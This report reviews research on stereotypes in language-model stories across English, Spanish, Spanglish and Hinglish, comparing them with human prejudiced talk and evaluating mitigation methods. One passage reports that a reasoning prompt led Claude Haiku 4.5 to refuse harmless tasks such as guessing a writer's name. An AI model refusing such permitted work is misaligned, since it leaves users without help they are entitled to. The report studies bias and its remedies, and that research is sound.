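Testing whether a stereotype spreads from one language to another requires a different experiment, because a model could have learned a stereotype that appears in both languages from text in either one. Researchers could invent a people, train the model further on English stories in which its members are always stingy, and then ask for stories about them in Spanish and Spanglish. No Spanish text mentions these people, so if they were stingy in the Spanish stories more often than before the extra training, the stereotype must have spread from English.

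## How does this text resemble prejudiced talk about minorities?

The stereotypes in model text cover much the same subjects as the ones people hold, but usually in a friendlier tone. Prejudiced speakers tend to state their generalisations aloud, while a model's often become visible only when someone counts the characters in hundreds of stories.

### Topics, disclaimers and stories

In *Prejudice in discourse* (1984), the Dutch linguist Teun van Dijk analysed interviews in which Amsterdam residents talked about immigrant workers from Morocco and Turkey and about black citizens from Suriname. The research grew to hundreds of interviews in Amsterdam and San Diego. Van Dijk later reported in *From Text Grammar to Critical Discourse Analysis* that talk about "foreigners" kept returning to a few topics: how different they are, how they break rules or laws, and how they threaten the economy or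 the local way of life.

Speakers often protected themselves with a disclaimer, such as "I have nothing against Blacks, but..." Van Dijk calls this an *apparent* denial because what followed the "but" was negative, as was most of the rest of the conversation. *New(s) Racism*, van Dijk's study of the press, describes other disclaimers. In apparent empathy, the speaker expresses pity for refugees before objecting to them. In a transfer, the speaker claims to be tolerant and attributes the objection to someone else, as when a shop owner says that the customers wouldn't like a foreign assistant.

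Van Dijk, quoted in the blog post *Strategies of Denial of Racism* (Vridar, 2019), observes that disclaimers tend to appear in the more racist texts. Polite framing is therefore poor evidence that a text is fair.

Abraham-Van der Mark (1989), in *I don't discriminate, but*, examined stories from fifty interviews with Dutch residents of a poor Amsterdam neighbourhood where more than a third of the people belonged to ethnic minorities. Linguists divide such stories into a setting, a complication, an evaluation and a resolution. In one story, the setting is the speaker's own street, and the complication is a driver who refuses to reverse and let her husband's car through. She isn't sure whether the driver is Moroccan or Turkish, but in her evaluation she treats the driver as typical of a group, saying that this kind of thing happens "very often nowadays".

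Many of the complications were trivial, such as a Moroccan eating chicken by hand, and few of the stories had a lasting resolution. Van Dijk also found few resolutions and suggests that the speakers saw no solution to what they considered a problem with foreigners. But people mostly tell stories about things that go wrong, so stories about Dutch neighbours would probably have been negative too. Comparing the two sets of stories would show how much of the negativity was prejudice.

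### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists describe stereotypes more compactly. According to the *stereotype content model*, people judge a group by whether it means well (warmth) and whether it can achieve its aims (competence). Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, link each combination to an emotion:

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
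| High warmth | Pity (elderly people, housewives) | Admiration (one's own group) |
| Low warmth | Contempt (welfare recipients) | Envy (rich people, Asian Americans) |

In one study, 73 students and 38 other adults, mostly from Massachusetts, rated how American society views 23 groups, including how competent it considers them. They also rated each group's status, based on its members' job prestige, economic success and education. The correlation between status and competence was 0.98 in the students' average ratings and 0.97 in the other adults'. Averaging makes such correlations look stronger, but the typical correlation within one person's ratings was still 0.83 for students and 0.64 for the other adults.

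Education and income are parts of status. If a story gives a character little schooling and a badly paid job, readers may think she is less capable, even if the story never mentions her intelligence. Personality belongs mostly to warmth, which the study measured with words like "sincere" and "good natured".

Work ethic is harder to classify. Fiske and colleagues connect laziness with a low-competence stereotype of Black Americans, and excessive hard work with a high-competence stereotype of Asian Americans. But people can call a cleaner hardworking without thinking she is clever or successful.

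Hispanic people had no clear position in the study. In the students' ratings, they clustered with poor people and welfare recipients, while in the other adults' ratings they fell in the middle on both warmth and competence. Both samples rated house cleaners and migrant workers as more warm than competent. If readers today think similarly, a model that keeps making its Latina characters cleaners attaches a clearer and more condescending stereotype to those characters than the word "Hispanic" would.

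### Model stereotypes compared with people's

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked three models to list 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories, such as races, genders and occupations. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and a base version of Llama 3, which had no chatbot training. All three now have successors. The researchers sorted the answers into 14 dimensions and compared them with descriptions that people had written in earlier studies.

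The models wrote about each dimension roughly as often as people did, with correlations of about 0.94 to 0.96. Ability, assertiveness, morality and sociability were the four most common in every case. The models differed more from people in how favourable their descriptions were. On the scale below, −1 means that all the descriptions were at the low end (such as "dishonest" for morality), and 1 that all were at the high end:

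| | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Status | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Sociability | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Morality | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.14 |

The two chatbots described groups as much more moral and sociable than people did, while the base model was about as negative as people or slightly more so. Alignment training may therefore do more to make stereotypes flattering than to change their topics. Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3 would test this better, because the three models also differ in other ways. The close match in topics is less striking because ability and morality come up in descriptions of almost anyone.

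The harmful associations in the *StereoTales* stories mostly involved schooling, work and money, which are matters of status, whereas van Dijk's interviewees often talked about crime and threats. But the tasks also differed, since a request for a short story about an immigrant playing chess is less likely to prompt complaints about immigration than an interview about one's neighbours.

Generated conversations are a closer match to van Dijk's material. In *They Are Uncultured*, Dammu and colleagues (2024) had eight models write conversations about hiring people of different castes and races. Seven produced many conversations with covert harms, which are demeaning views expressed in neutral-sounding language that existing detection methods were unlikely to catch. The views were more extreme about caste than about race. The models are long out of date, but the result shows that a conversation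 can resemble prejudiced talk without containing slurs.

### Attitudes to Spanglish and Hinglish

People also hold stereotypes about language mixing itself, which a model could learn from their writing. *Las actitudes lingüísticas y los estereotipos asociados al spanglish* (Domínguez Solera, 2025) found mostly negative attitudes to Spanglish on Twitter. The tweets linked it to intellectual laziness and low social standing, but also to showing off. Some of the hostility came from a wish to protect "pure" Spanish. People who mix languages without thinking about it have little reason to tweet about it, so the study is better evidence of which stereotypes exist than of how many people hold them.

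Spanglish also attracts hostility from defenders of English. *Does the Spanish language threaten or thread the American cultural identity?* (Yang, 2026) cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who warned that Hispanic immigration could divide the United States into two peoples with two languages. Van Dijk found this kind of threat in everyday talk. But for many bilingual people, Spanglish expresses an identity that draws on both cultures.

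Hinglish probably has more prestige in India than Spanglish has in the United States. Many Indians connect English with good schools and office jobs, so English words in a Hindi sentence can suggest that the speaker has had both. Pepsi advertised in India with the Hinglish slogan "Yeh dil maange more" ("This heart wants more"). In the United States, the Spanish in a Spanglish sentence stands out and suggests that the speaker belongs to a minority. The abstract of *Code-switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs* combines results for the two mixtures, which could hide opposite effects on how educated or wealthy the characters are.

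People also judge language mixing differently depending on who does it. The anthropologist Jane Hill used the term *Mock Spanish* for the joking Spanish of white English speakers, such as "no problemo" or "hasta la vista, baby". She argued that such phrases make the speaker seem relaxed and funny, but that the joke relies on a demeaning picture of Spanish speakers. Few people mind that the Spanish word is "problema", while Latinos who mix the same two languages often face criticism for it.

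Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa argue that the problem lies with listeners, who hear speakers from racialised groups (those whom others treat as a separate race) as deficient even when those speakers use language that would sound correct or impressive from a white person. In a 2017 article that Yang quotes, they treat this way of hearing as a central part of the ideology. If they are right, speaking "properly" won't protect someone from being judged this way.

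Researchers could test this on a model by changing only the name signed under a Spanglish message, for example from Emily Larson to María Hernández. If the model suggests a language degree to Emily and a cleaning job to María, the language mixing alone can't explain the difference. They could also check the replies for Mock Spanish. Answering a Spanglish question about taxes with "No problemo, amigo!" makes fun of the user's way of writing, even though the reply is friendly.

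### Prejudice in code-mixed comments

Bilingual people also express prejudice in mixed language. *IndRegBias* (Panda, Anil and Shukla, 2026) analyses 25,000 comments from Reddit and YouTube discussions about Indian regions, some in English and others mixing English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Malayalam. Student annotators judged that 13,015 of them, or 52%, contained a stereotype about people from a region. They rated 20% of these as severe, 51% as moderate and 29% as mild, a category that includes flattering stereotypes such as "Himachalis are so sweet". The researchers chose discussions of regional tensions, so the 52% is not an estimate of how common such prejudice is in Indian comments generally.

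The comments contain some of the patterns van Dijk described. One begins "No offence, but" and then tells Kannadigas, people from the southern state of Karnataka, to relax about language. Another, mixing Marathi, Hindi and English, portrays Marathi people as doing nothing but complaining about outsiders and voting for one party. The severe comments mostly accused regions of crime and corruption, intolerance, or poverty and backwardness.

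A model trained on comments like these might learn to associate Hinglish with regional insults. Those insults would be stereotypes that people express in Hinglish about other Indians, which are different from stereotypes about people who write Hinglish. If a Hinglish prompt leads to a story that mocks someone from Bihar, the story need not reflect a stereotype about the user, who may not belong to the group it demeans. A test that counts harm to "the Indian community" as a whole can't distinguish these two kinds of stereotype.

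Panda and colleagues also tested whether open models could detect the prejudice. Most did poorly when given only instructions or a few examples, but further training on labelled comments improved the results considerably. A study that uses a model without this training to find stereotypes in Hinglish text may therefore miss many of them.

### Where the likeness breaks down

The Amsterdam residents had motives for talking as they did. Most had little schooling or money, and Abraham-Van der Mark argues that their stories exaggerated the difference in power between them and their new neighbours. A language model has no neighbourhood or social position to defend, but it can produce similar talk because people with such motives wrote some of its training text.

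Politeness also has a different origin. A speaker uses a disclaimer to avoid looking racist, while a chatbot's answers are polite largely because alignment training rewards inoffensive ones. The result can still resemble an apparent denial. GPT-4 generated praise for African Americans when a prompt named them but linked their dialect to bad traits. However, a listener hears both halves of "I have nothing against them, but...", while a chatbot's praise and its unfavourable judgment may go to two different users, neither of whom can see the contradiction.

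In prejudiced talk, a person may tell a story about one driver and add that "they" are all like that. Model text can leave the generalisation unstated, for example by describing one immigrant who cleans offices without saying anything about immigrants in general.

Researchers could still apply the linguists' four-part scheme to stories written by models, recording who causes the complication and who resolves it. Suppose immigrant and local characters appear equally often and have the same jobs, but the immigrants cause the trouble in 30% of the stories and the locals in 10%. Counting jobs and education would not reveal this difference, which is much like the one in the Amsterdam stories.

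### Can equal error rates do unequal damage?

Ducel and colleagues argue that bias does more damage to communities that already face discrimination. If so, a model that makes the same share of harmful errors about every group can still hurt some groups more than others. The argument is convincing for decisions about jobs or loans.

A hiring model wrongly rejects 5% of the qualified applicants from each of two groups. Each rejected person has applied for three other jobs. Applicants from one group have a 50% chance of getting each of those jobs, while discrimination lowers the chance to 20% for the other group. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of ending up with no job is

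first group: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

second group: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%

The model makes errors equally often for both groups, but an error is about four times as likely to leave someone in the second group without work. Equal error rates are not enough, then, to make the system's effects equal.

The argument is less certain for stories. A stereotype that readers already believe may seem more credible and reinforce discrimination they can act on. But one more story may change little for readers who have often met the stereotype, and a new stereotype about an unfamiliar group could change their beliefs more. The total damage from a familiar stereotype can still be very large, even if each additional story adds little.

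Van Dijk's work on the press suggests another reason the damage could be unequal. Minorities have less access to journalists, so they have fewer chances to answer a hostile report. Answering a chatbot is harder still, because the people it describes usually don't see the text.

The argument also requires knowing who is disadvantaged in a particular place. Indian Americans have high average incomes, though they still face discrimination, and a Hinglish speaker in Delhi may be better off than most of the city's residents. A story that makes an Indian character a cleaner could do different harm in Delhi than in Texas. Treating "the Indian community" as one disadvantaged group hides these differences between places, as well as differences of caste and region.

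### Does stereotyped text change readers' minds?

Van Dijk argues that people learn racist beliefs largely from what they read and hear. He thinks the media have particular influence because many white readers have little daily contact with minorities and few other sources of information about them. Headlines also make negative topics easier to remember. These reasons are plausible, but van Dijk infers the effect from the content of the news and the position of the press. He does not measure readers' beliefs before and after they read a report.

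It is also unclear how far the argument applies to chatbots. Thousands of people read the same newspaper report and can discuss and criticise it. Chatbot users each see a different story, and many will read only one or two about a given group. The influence on each reader may be small, but a slight, consistent slant could still matter across a billion users.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of two sets of ten model-written stories. In one set, eight of the ten Latino characters would have low-paid jobs, and in the other, only a realistic number would. A week later, participants would estimate how many Latino adults have a degree and choose between equally qualified job applicants. Detecting a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations on the estimates with 80% probability would require about 1,570 people in each group. Some participants should read the stereotyped stories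 with a warning that a model wrote them, since people may discount what a chatbot writes, or may trust it more than they would a neighbour.

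## What reduces stereotyping across languages?

Telling a model not to rely on stereotypes reduces them a little, and having models criticise and revise an answer looked more effective in one very small study. Training a model against bias in English also reduces bias in other languages, but it can make the model worse at using those languages. Researchers don't appear to have tested any of these remedies on code-switched prompts.

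### Instructions in the prompt

For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues had 23 models write stories from the same 3,555 prompts with three different instructions. One version gave no instruction about fairness. Another asked for "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and the last told the model to make sure that the story "does not propagate or rely on stereotypes". The researchers then counted the associations that were statistically significant in at least two models:

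| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
| Do not rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

The request for fairness made no measurable difference. The ban on stereotypes eliminated 148 associations, but 82 new ones appeared. If the ban had no effect, about as many associations should appear as disappear, and a gap this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.00002 after correction for multiple tests). Among harmful associations, 30 disappeared and 17 appeared, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12 after correction). Even if that reduction is real, 64 of the original 94 harmful associations remained under the ban.

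The paper's main text describes the fairness instruction as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but the wording in the appendix mentions neither diversity nor characters. The test therefore shows that a vague request for fairness doesn't help, but leaves open whether asking for a varied cast would.

The ban also reduced associations outside the harmful group, which fell from 299 to 246, or 18%, compared with 14% for the harmful ones. It seems to have made characters a little less predictable in general, rather than specifically less stereotyped. Le Jeune and colleagues don't report the results by language, and the ban may work better in some languages than in others.

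### Editing a finished text

Rinki and colleagues instead tested having a model edit its own text in ten South Asian languages. The model first wrote a to-do list, a description of hobbies or a story, and then received that text back with a request to edit out any bias. The simple request mentioned only "bias", while the detailed one named marital status, number of children, gender and religion. Both included instructions to make only necessary edits and leave unbiased text alone.

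In the four Dravidian languages, the average bias score for to-do lists fell from 0.125 to 0.109 with the simple request and 0.100 with the detailed one. The detailed request also reduced scores for hobbies, and both reductions were statistically significant. In the six Indo-Aryan languages, which include Hindi, the detailed request reduced the to-do list score only from 0.177 to 0.174, and no reduction was significant.

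Rinki and colleagues conclude that gender roles are more rigidly encoded in the Indo-Aryan languages. That may be right, but the score is a poor measure of whether editing reduced stereotyping, because it counts words such as "chore" wherever they appear. A revised list in which a woman shares the chores with her husband can score as badly as the original. The old model they used, mT0-xxl, may also have returned many texts nearly unchanged.

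The requests were in English, even for texts in other languages, because requests in the local languages often produced poor or irrelevant output. Current models follow instructions in Hindi or Tamil much better, so it is worth testing whether a request in the language of the text works better than one in English.

### Critique and revision

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) compared three remedies for bias against writers of African American English. The study used only 15 sentences, each written in both standard English and African American English. For each version, a model did eight tasks, such as choosing adjectives for the writer, suggesting jobs and deciding whether to trust the writer with something important.

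The remedies were:

- **A fairness role:** the prompt told the model that it was an unbiased linguistic analyst and should ignore dialect.
- **Written reasoning:** the prompt told the model to work step by step and check whether its judgment depended on what the person said or how they said it.
- **Critique and revision:** one model call produced an answer, another looked for unsupported assumptions and stereotypes in it, and a third rewrote it.

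Another language model scored every answer for bias from 1 (least) to 10. These are the average scores for African American English minus those for standard English:

| Model | No remedy | Fairness role | Written reasoning | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

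Critique and revision produced the smallest gap for every model. Written reasoning had opposite effects in Claude and Llama. Claude began to refuse some of the tasks, such as guessing the writer's name. Llama judged 14 of the 15 standard English writers trustworthy and only 2 of the 15 African American English writers, compared with 11 and 7 before. The reasoning prompt explicitly warned Llama against judging people by their dialect, so a warning isn't enough to prevent it.

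The differences between the remedies are less certain than the table suggests. If the 120 answers per dialect were independent, the published standard deviations would give each gap a margin of error of 0.3 to 0.8 points. Claude's improvement over no remedy is probably real, but the differences between its three remedies could easily be chance. So could every gap for Phi-4 Mini. The sentence pairs are also imperfect, since one of the "standard" sentences contains "ain't". All three models are small, and far stronger ones are now available.

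Another problem is that models did both the revising and the scoring. If the critic and the judge fail to detect the same stereotypes, revised answers that still contain them will get good scores. Ullasci and colleagues call their results exploratory and plan to use human raters next.

### How well do models recognise harmful stereotypes?

Critique helps only if the critic notices the stereotype. In *StereoTales*, the 23 models that wrote the stories also rated how harmful 1,580 associations were, answering the same questions as the human panel. The average ratings of models and people had a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because only about eight people rated each association.

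In the remaining disagreements, models were more lenient than people about education, employment, income, age, religion and immigration status, and stricter about gender. Education, employment and income appear in many of the models' harmful associations, so a model checking its own stories is too lenient about some of the stereotypes it produces most.

Using a critic model from another company may not help much. Some companies' models were stricter overall, but after Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for this, American, European and Chinese models tended to underrate the same kinds of harm. The human raters were all British, however, and a panel elsewhere might disagree with the models about different attributes.

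Checking a story for stereotypes is also harder than rating an association. The models in this test were given the generalisation explicitly, for example that low-income characters tended to have little education, but a single story can't reveal such a pattern. Ullasci's critic had an easier task because an answer that calls a writer "lazy" states the judgment openly. For stories, a developer could give the critic a hundred at a time, with a count of the characters' jobs and schooling.

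Stereotypes are even harder for models to recognize in mixed-language text. When Panda and colleagues tested models on comments about Indian regions, many of them code-mixed, Qwen3-8B struggled to label compliments such as "Great business mind" as stereotypes. They suggest, but don't test, that this happens because the model was trained to be helpful and positive. The failure matters because chatbots' stereotypes are often flattering.

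### Training in English, testing in other languages

Developers can also train the bias out of a model, and it would be convenient if they only had to do so in English. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this on Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all since succeeded by newer models. They used two methods, both with English data only:

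- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues a model's training on suitable text. The main dataset was Panda, whose 95,000 sentences include versions with the gender, race or age of the people changed.
- **Direct preference optimisation** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The dataset, BiasDPO, had only about 1,100 examples.

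Fine-tuning on Panda reduced stereotyping on nearly every model and test in the other languages. Preference training reduced it on all the tests only for the two Aya models. The four models had limited room to improve because, before training, they preferred the stereotyped sentence in about 58% to 62% of pairs on one of the tests, where 50% would mean no preference.

The benefits varied by language and type of bias. On the test with the most languages, they were smaller in Catalan and Maltese than in French or German, and also small in Spanish. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on Panda strongly reduced age bias in English, Dutch and Spanish, but had less effect on bias about wealth and class, which Panda doesn't cover. None of the bias tests included Hindi.

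Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text in a language helps predict how well the benefit carries over to that language. Their evidence mostly concerns toxicity, meaning insults, threats and other abusive text. For stereotypes, the correlation was significant in only one model, and the test covered too few languages to be conclusive.

As a side effect, fine-tuning on Panda sharply reduced the models' ability to answer factual questions and reply in the prompt's language, and made their text more repetitive. Preference training also had side effects, making the Aya models' text less fluent but more varied. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend training against bias in each language separately, which requires suitable data in those languages. This seems right for Hindi or Tamil, but it isn't obvious how to apply it to Spanglish, which has no standard form.

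### Removing features inside a model

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* found that removing a single feature inside a model sometimes increased the measured bias. This happened because a feature that responds differently to stereotyped and alternative answers doesn't necessarily favour the stereotype. For example, a feature that responds to "grandfather" in a question about who struggles with a phone might make the stereotyped answer more likely or less likely. Removing the feature reduces bias in the first case and increases it in the second.

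In the set of Llama features with the largest average effect, 62.5% of the measured changes were reductions in bias, compared with 43.4% in another set from the same model. Removing features related to disability increased bias in the first Llama set but reduced it in Gemma. A developer would therefore have to test each removal in every language and for every kind of stereotype before using it.

### When a lower score isn't an improvement

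Most of these studies judge a remedy by whether an average score falls. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) shows why this can mislead when the scores compare preferences between two sentences. It tested ten open models in eight languages, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores mean a preference for the stereotype. The average was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi, so the models looked almost neutral in Hindi. Rewording the English items moved the average by only about 0.008.

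But the individual Hindi scores were no closer to 0.5. The models' preferences were about as strong, but they followed the stereotypes in the English test less closely, so more of them cancelled out in the average. As a hypothetical example, two items that each score 0.6 average 0.6. If their scores change to 0.7 and 0.3, the average is a perfect 0.5, although both preferences are stronger.

Kumar compared languages rather than models before and after a remedy, but the same thing could happen when training changes a model's preferences. Researchers can check for this by also reporting the average distance from 0.5. They also need enough test items. Kumar estimates that reliably detecting a shift of 0.02 in one model and language takes about 850.

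Translated test items also make debiasing harder to measure. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) presents a debiasing method for multilingual models and tests it partly on an American set of sentence pairs that DeepL translated into four more languages, including Chinese and Japanese. Because the pairs were written for an American context, lower scores on the Japanese version don't necessarily mean fewer Japanese stereotypes.

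### Losing cultural knowledge

A model can avoid stereotypes by refusing to draw any conclusions from cultural details, but it then misses correct conclusions too. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect in Japanese in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, using pairs of questions that differ in one sentence. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are dating, one is a man and the other is a woman, and the question is which is female. In the bias version, Suzuki has hit Sato, which doesn't reveal anyone's gender, so the right answer is "unknown". In the cultural version, Sato celebrated Shichi-go-san at ages three and seven. Girls celebrate this festival at those ages and boys at five, so the right answer is Sato.

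The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3, all of which now have successors. The remedies included warnings about bias, several kinds of written reasoning, and fine-tuning. They reduced accuracy by up to 75% on the cultural questions, and by less on questions about general common sense. Remedies that reduced bias more also tended to reduce cultural accuracy more.

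The test format probably contributes to this trade-off, because "unknown" is the right answer to every bias question but the wrong answer to most of the cultural ones. A remedy that only makes a model answer "unknown" more often will therefore improve its bias score and worsen its cultural score, without changing the model's knowledge.

Stories have no "unknown" option, so the drawback would be different. A model told to avoid stereotypes might stop assuming that the father in a story about a Mexican family is a gardener, but it might also leave out the grandmother's tamales, which the user may have wanted. Telling the model to vary the characters' jobs and education would be less likely to remove the tamales than telling it to avoid stereotypes in general.

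### Remedies for code-switched prompts

None of these studies tested a remedy on Spanglish or Hinglish prompts. Such tests may exist, but they are hard to find. Even experiments on reducing bias in several languages are fairly scarce, according to a survey cited in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*. *Safety Alignment Illusion* provides Hinglish prompts that researchers could use to compare a model before and after a remedy.

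A test on mixed prompts should measure the gap between languages as well as the total amount of stereotyping, since a remedy can reduce one and increase the other. Suppose an instruction reduces the share of stereotyped stories from 10% to 5% for English prompts and from 16% to 14% for Spanglish ones. Both groups get fewer stereotyped stories, but the gap grows from 6 percentage points to 9. Ullasci and colleagues' results for Phi-4 Mini may show this pattern. Written reasoning reduced the model's bias scores for both dialects, but the gap between them grew very slightly.

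One possible remedy is to translate a mixed prompt into English before the model answers it. This would remove the linguistic cue, so it should help if the cue causes the stereotyping. But translation could also discard details the user cares about, and it wouldn't help with stereotypes that are stronger in English, as some about Latin Americans were in *StereoTales*.

Adding an English instruction to avoid stereotypes also makes a Spanglish prompt more English, which might change the story regardless of the instruction's content. Researchers could control for this by replacing the instruction with an irrelevant English sentence of the same length, such as one about the text's layout, and comparing the two sets of stories.
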